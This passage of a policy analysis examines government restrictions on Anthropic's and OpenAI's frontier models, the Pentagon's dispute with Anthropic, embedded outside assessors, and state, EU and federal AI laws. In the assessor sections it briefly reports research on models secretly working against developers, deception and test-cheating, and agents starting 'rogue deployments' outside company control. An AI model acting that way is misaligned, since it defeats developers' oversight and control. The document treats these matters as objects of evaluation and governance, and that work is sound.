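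In its defence, the government says the order expressly rules out licensing. Yet when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with a system in which nobody needs approval.

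The best test would be a case in which a developer refused a government request and released its model anyway. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic came close to this by keeping Fable 5 available, and the government responded with a ban. This supports Conner's argument, but it is only one case, and the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts.

Critics on the right have reached similar conclusions. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the testing programme as an involuntary approval system. Even Sacks, who had defended the ban, complained in July that the United States could lose the AI race if it "bog[ged]" itself down. He said this after Kimi K3 had matched or beaten the American models on at least one benchmark.

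A licensing requirement may be reasonable, since governments already license drugs and aircraft. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* welcomes the order's plan for an official test of dangerous capability, which any workable mandatory system would need. But an openly mandatory system would require legal authority, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit scheme without a statute. By calling the process voluntary, the administration gets some of the effects of a licence without having to ask Congress for that authority.

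Conner also worries about favouritism. Without published criteria, a president could give one party's campaign early access to a new model and deny it to the other's, or hold back a company's model while a competitor's went on sale. Conner presents these only as possibilities, but the public would have trouble finding out if they happened.

### Foreign users and allied governments

On the day Trump signed his order, Anthropic extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries. Ten days later, the directive barred foreign nationals, from allied and adversary countries alike, from using Anthropic's newest models. A hospital in France that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost that service over a weekend because of a disagreement in the United States.

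*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such episodes will push other countries to look elsewhere. Some will try to build their own frontier models. A group of British companies has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model, and the European Commission has proposed measures to expand the computing infrastructure such models need. Others may settle for open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which nobody can switch off from abroad. Singapore has already based its national programme on one of these, Alibaba's Qwen.

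If many customers switched to open-weight models, the restrictions could partly defeat their own purpose, because no provider can monitor or withdraw a downloaded model. Foreign users would also have to accept less capable models, since the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. But a company that mainly needs reliable service may still be better off with an older model that no one can suddenly withdraw.

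RUSI accepts that governments can have good reasons to examine a model before release. It contrasts the US order with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when the European AI Office can demand information from a developer and evaluate its model. Developers in Europe can therefore prepare for these powers, while the threshold in the US order is classified.

Allied governments also don't know whether they can get early access. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. European power grids and banks run on the same software as American ones, so an ally that gets the model late has less time to fix its own systems.

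### The Defense Department's demand for fewer restrictions

While the Commerce Department was restricting Anthropic's models, the Defense Department was fighting the company in court because it wanted to use them more freely. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Defense Department wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", and the negotiations failed.

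The department responded early in 2026 by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The designation went further than changing suppliers by restricting defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department.

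Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. The courts disagreed:

- In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".
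- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other power by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported the majority's view that the department had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems.

The September ruling left the department with a valid legal basis for its restrictions. The panel delayed the effect of its decision, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

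The department has a serious argument that an elected government, acting within the law, should decide how to defend the country, and that a commander can't easily rely on software if its maker may object to a mission. But "all lawful purposes" gives less protection than it seems to, because the executive branch usually makes the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret, and legislators wrote most surveillance law before a machine could read millions of people's messages. Anthropic's two conditions would also have left the military free to use Claude for most of its work.

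Conner and Allen both cite the dispute as a reason to distrust the administration's control over releases. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth helped their case when he celebrated the Commerce Department's ban on Fable 5 and said it showed the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. His reaction doesn't prove that the ban was a punishment, but it made the ban harder for officials to present as a neutral safety decision.

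### Legitimacy, expertise and review

A government has a better claim than a provider to decide how much risk the public should accept. Most victims of a cyberattack are not customers of Anthropic or OpenAI and have no influence over either company, but many can vote. A government can also apply one rule to every provider, while providers that agreed on the same rule among themselves might break antitrust law.

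Security agencies have information that providers lack. The NSA, for example, may have classified intelligence about which flaws foreign hackers already use and which organisations they plan to attack. This could help in choosing early partners and deciding which flaws those partners should fix first. Officials can also direct help to organisations that providers would not think to invite, such as a rural hospital.

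Expertise is less useful when nobody can check how officials apply it. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps to set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. Outside experts can't repeat the tests because they are classified. The Amazon finding shows why review from outside the government is useful. Once Anthropic and Stamos could examine the research, they gave specific reasons to doubt that it revealed a new danger, and the government didn't publish a technical reply.

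The June directive also gave Anthropic less procedural protection than OpenAI gives many of its customers. OpenAI usually gives a company a warning and seven days before cutting off its API access, while Anthropic got an immediate order without specific reasons. A real emergency can justify acting before giving reasons, but the government should then provide them within days, and an independent judge should be able to review them.

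Courts can review restrictions on access when the government uses a formal legal power. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's designation because it was an official decision, and two courts examined it even though it involved national security. The voluntary system is less accountable in this respect than an open ban, because it leaves courts much less to review. When OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6, a security firm missing from the list of 20 had no government order to contest. OpenAI could say that it had only done what officials asked, and officials could say that OpenAI had agreed.

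Conner wants Congress to let the government restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent and fair. Judges already examine classified evidence in private in some national security cases, so they could review a restriction even if the test results were secret. They would have to act quickly, though, because the ban on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks and an ordinary lawsuit takes much longer.

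## Outside assessors and legislation

A court reviews a decision only after somebody sues. Assessors who work inside the companies and officials who enforce safety laws can examine a provider's conduct continuously. Both kinds of oversight grew quickly in 2026, but they deal mostly with whether a model is dangerous and much less with whether a provider treats its users fairly.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

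Until recently, outside testers usually got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some serious risks also come from a company's own use of a model, or from gaps in its monitoring, and a tester can't find those by sending prompts.

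In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations taking part: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

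| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices, including how much AI speeds up its research | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions of sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
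| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); later, a test of its monitors | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Public, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Public, with possible redactions; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
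| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

None of these assignments covers verification, the choice of early partners or suspensions. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest, because Amodei's pledge included checking that the company keeps its safety commitments. If Anthropic argues that a model is safe to offer because only vetted customers can use its hacking abilities, METR could examine the vetting. But METR would be looking for dangerous applicants whom Anthropic had let in, and wrongly turning away a penetration tester wouldn't count as a safety problem.

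The assessors' earlier work had a similar focus. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running outside the company's control, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. Such work is a good use of scarce experts, but it doesn't help a customer disputing a ban.

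Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The examiners have more power, since a bank can't remove them and their agency can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. But bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, while METR publishes its conclusions.

### What follows from a bad finding

METR has already criticised Anthropic in public. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report's evidence was inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's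 release. The main consequence of the criticism was a better report, since METR expected Anthropic to revise it.

The finding in November was more serious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but thought the mid-July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders know how the public version of Anthropic's August report differed from the private one because METR, which was reviewing the report, had read both. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible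 that the true figure was above two. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out most of this doubt.

Readers still have to take much of METR's own work on trust, because they can't check its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, which prevents a company from quietly removing inconvenient evidence.

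Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, such as a log, before publishing that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

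Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce also sends its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than complaining to the team under review, because the committee has power over the company. The terms Transluce describes don't require the committee to act on the findings.

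Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the work because OpenAI allowed it voluntarily. That judgement seems fair for a six-week pilot, provided the fuller assessment planned for early 2027 takes place.

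### Leaks

An assessor with deep access can lose valuable secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied this risk in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the think tank RUSI with funding from Google and based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They use three levels of access. At the lowest, an assessor can only send prompts, read the answers and consult basic documentation. At the middle level, the assessor can also see some of the model's internal numbers, fine-tune it and read fuller documentation. The highest level includes the weights, the training data and the developer's internal findings. Assessors can reach more accurate conclusions at the higher levels, but more can also be stolen from them.

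Hurel and colleagues rate each kind of access against each kind of risk. They rate permission to change a model's weights as the riskiest, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or hide a back door. Sending prompts is among the safest overall, though the risk of jailbreaks is still high. Stolen passwords and old accounts left open make every kind of access more dangerous, so many of the precautions they recommend are ordinary, such as hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically and records of each session. The ratings are experts' judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

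Two incidents suggest that the concern is reasonable:

- METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March. In May attackers also tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near misses.
- OpenAI described an outside cybersecurity test in which a model broke into a real website. A mistake in the set-up had left the test connected to the internet, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real site.

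These risks are a weak reason to stop assessors from reviewing access decisions. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of access that an assessor might need, from prompts to computing hardware, and none includes application files, partner lists or suspension records. To learn why a security firm failed verification, a reviewer would need the firm's application and the provider's notes on it. These records are confidential, and a leak could embarrass the firm or help a fraudster, but nobody could use them to copy a model.

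### Can assessors stay independent?

Most of the assessors depend on the company they assess to give them access, even when they don't take its money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI provides devices, workspace and computing power. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

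METR's published criticism is decent evidence that it doesn't simply protect its friends. It found fault with Anthropic's February report and suggested that the company had passed a warning threshold without acknowledging it. But those findings did Anthropic little harm. A better test would be a finding that delayed a profitable release, since Anthropic could then withdraw the invitation that METR's position depends on.

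Two other assessors have existing or potential commercial ties to AI developers. Anthropic also uses Accenture as an evaluator, although the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to large organisations. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. To its credit, Goodfire turned the idea down, but Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

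The most useful protection would be to have someone other than the provider choose the assessors, or at least guarantee their appointment for a fixed term. Providers could still pay for the work through a common fund. Assessors would then have less to lose by publishing findings the provider disliked.

### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. OpenAI defines two levels of serious harm, and its definition of the lower level closely follows the act's definition of a catastrophe.

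The act affects access decisions mainly through its disclosure requirements. With each new model, developers must disclose "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". This covers the rule that ordinary customers can't use Fable 5 to write exploits. It probably doesn't cover the rejection of one firm's application, since that isn't generally applicable, and it doesn't require a provider to tell users when it has weakened their answers.

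The act may also cover early access. Under the act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software, so a programme like Glasswing would probably count as deployment. The developer would then have to publish a report on the model, but the act doesn't require it to name the partners or explain why it chose them.

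Even if OpenAI broke its own rules on GPT-6 Astra, it would not necessarily have violated the duty to comply, for which California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that the act requires, but its promise to halt development at a Critical rating is in the separate Preparedness Framework. The attorney general would have to find the same commitment in the governance document or show that OpenAI had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

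New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered, so bad publicity would probably worry such a company more.

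Illinois goes further with SB 315, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much this helps users will depend on what the auditors check. If they compare a developer's conduct with its own safety framework, they could find that it had skipped identity checks it promised to make, but they would have no reason to object to needlessly strict checks.

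### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with access. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Its examples of safeguards include "limiting API access to vetted users" and expanding access gradually as the developer learns how people use the model. The code accepts tiered access as a safety measure but lets developers decide whom to vet and what proof to ask for.

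Outside evaluators get much better protection than other users. Signatories commit to giving them "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including versions of a model with fewer safeguards where appropriate. Signatories must also publish the criteria they use to judge applications from evaluators who want to study a model after its release. They agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, a promise close to the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024. Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as sufficient access, and this vagueness is the main weakness of the commitments.

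The AI Act has stronger enforcement than the state laws. The European AI Office can examine models, and the European Commission can require a developer to add safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act could help with hidden restrictions because it requires a developer to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer that secretly weakened some answers without describing the practice anywhere would find it hard to argue that it had met this duty. Anthropic could have argued that it met the duty with Fable 5, because it disclosed the practice in the system card. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, but an ordinary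 chatbot user doesn't have that specific right.

### Proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals as of early December, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
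- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would be much closer to bank examiners than those in METR's arrangement, because a company couldn't revoke their access. The Act's liability rule would give a developer a good reason to block dangerous requests but no comparable reason to allow harmless ones.

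A regulator that had to approve models before release could affect tiers by attaching conditions, such as allowing only vetted firms to use a model to write exploits. Firms would then have a public rule to read and perhaps challenge. But if "release" meant only general sale, a provider could still give a model to 200 chosen partners for months without seeking approval, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

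Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Court review would have been valuable in June, when the Commerce Department gave Anthropic no detailed reasons for its directive. But "imminent" is a demanding standard, because a model can be dangerous for months before anyone can show that a particular attack is about to happen.

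### Which decisions the mechanisms reach

The table sets the provider's main decisions against these mechanisms. The last column covers the main provisions of the three bills in Congress.

| Decision | Embedded assessors | State laws | EU code and AI Act | Federal bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a capability | See much of the evidence; can criticise | Officials see the published framework; can penalise breaches | Officials see the framework and risk reports; can require changes | Officials would see test results; could block a model |
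| Enforce the restriction | See some safeguards, mainly against misbehaving models; can criticise | Officials see a general description; can penalise breaches | Officials can inspect safeguards and require stronger ones | Officials could block a model with weak safeguards |
| Disclose it to users | Outside their assignments | Officials see general restrictions; can penalise omissions | Officials see what developers tell companies that build on the model; can require corrections | No main provision |
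| Admit applicants | METR might see whether vetting keeps attackers out; can criticise | Officials see general conditions; can't change a refusal | Officials see criteria for outside evaluators; can enforce only those | No main provision |
| Select early partners | Outside their assignments | Officials see a report on the model; can't change the choice | Officials can restrict early access; can't add a partner | Officials might approve or block early access, depending on the definition of release |
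| Suspend a customer | Outside their assignments | No power over individual cases | Some protection for outside evaluators only | No main provision |
| Favour itself | METR sees how much Anthropic gains from AI in research; can criticise | Officials see summaries of risks from internal use; no rule on competitors | No rule on competitors | The SAFE AI Act could slow the growth of capabilities |

The mechanisms are strongest in the first two rows, which concern model safety. In the other rows, they give outsiders little information and almost no power, with the main exception being the European protection for evaluators.

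The existing powers also mostly push providers toward restricting access. Officials in Brussels can make a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and officials in Sacramento can punish it for failing to apply a promised safeguard, but neither can use these laws to make it admit an honest applicant. In the decision rule for blocking requests, the laws make the provider bear more of the harm $H$ but leave the loss $B$ from false positives with the customer. A provider that wants to avoid legal trouble should therefore set stricter classifiers and entry requirements than it otherwise would.

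Legislators can reasonably start with catastrophes, since a rejected application is a much smaller harm than an epidemic. But stricter safety laws are likely to shut out more honest users, and none of these laws requires anyone to count those users.

### Cost and delay

An outside review of admissions would be fairly cheap. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a verification programme rejects small firms more often than large ones with similar evidence. If the true rejection rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of files needed from each group is roughly

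$$n = \frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With invented rates of 10% for large firms and 20% for small ones, $n$ is 196 in each group. The assessor would need to read 392 files, which at half an hour each is about five weeks' work for one person. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more files. With rates of 10% and 12%, the assessor would need more than 3,800 from each group, and the programme might not have that many applicants.

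A difference wouldn't prove unfairness either, because small firms may really have weaker security. The assessor would have to match firms with similar evidence and read the provider's reasons. Still, this is easier than much of what assessors already do, because waiting times and rejections are easy to count. By contrast, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies for the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify.

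A more serious objection to approval before release is that the delay could use up part of defenders' head start, as the government's voluntary review already can. The laws themselves would also be slow to take effect, with most of the SAFE AI Act's measures taking 18 months to start. Open-weight models took five to seven months to catch up with Mythos Preview, so at that pace they could close a similar gap about three times before those measures applied.

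A review of past decisions wouldn't delay a release, since the assessor could sample last quarter's applications while the provider kept admitting customers. It would also need less secrecy. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a flaw in a safeguard, which attackers could use. But an assessor who found that small firms waited three times as long as large ones for the same decision could publish the figure immediately without helping attackers.
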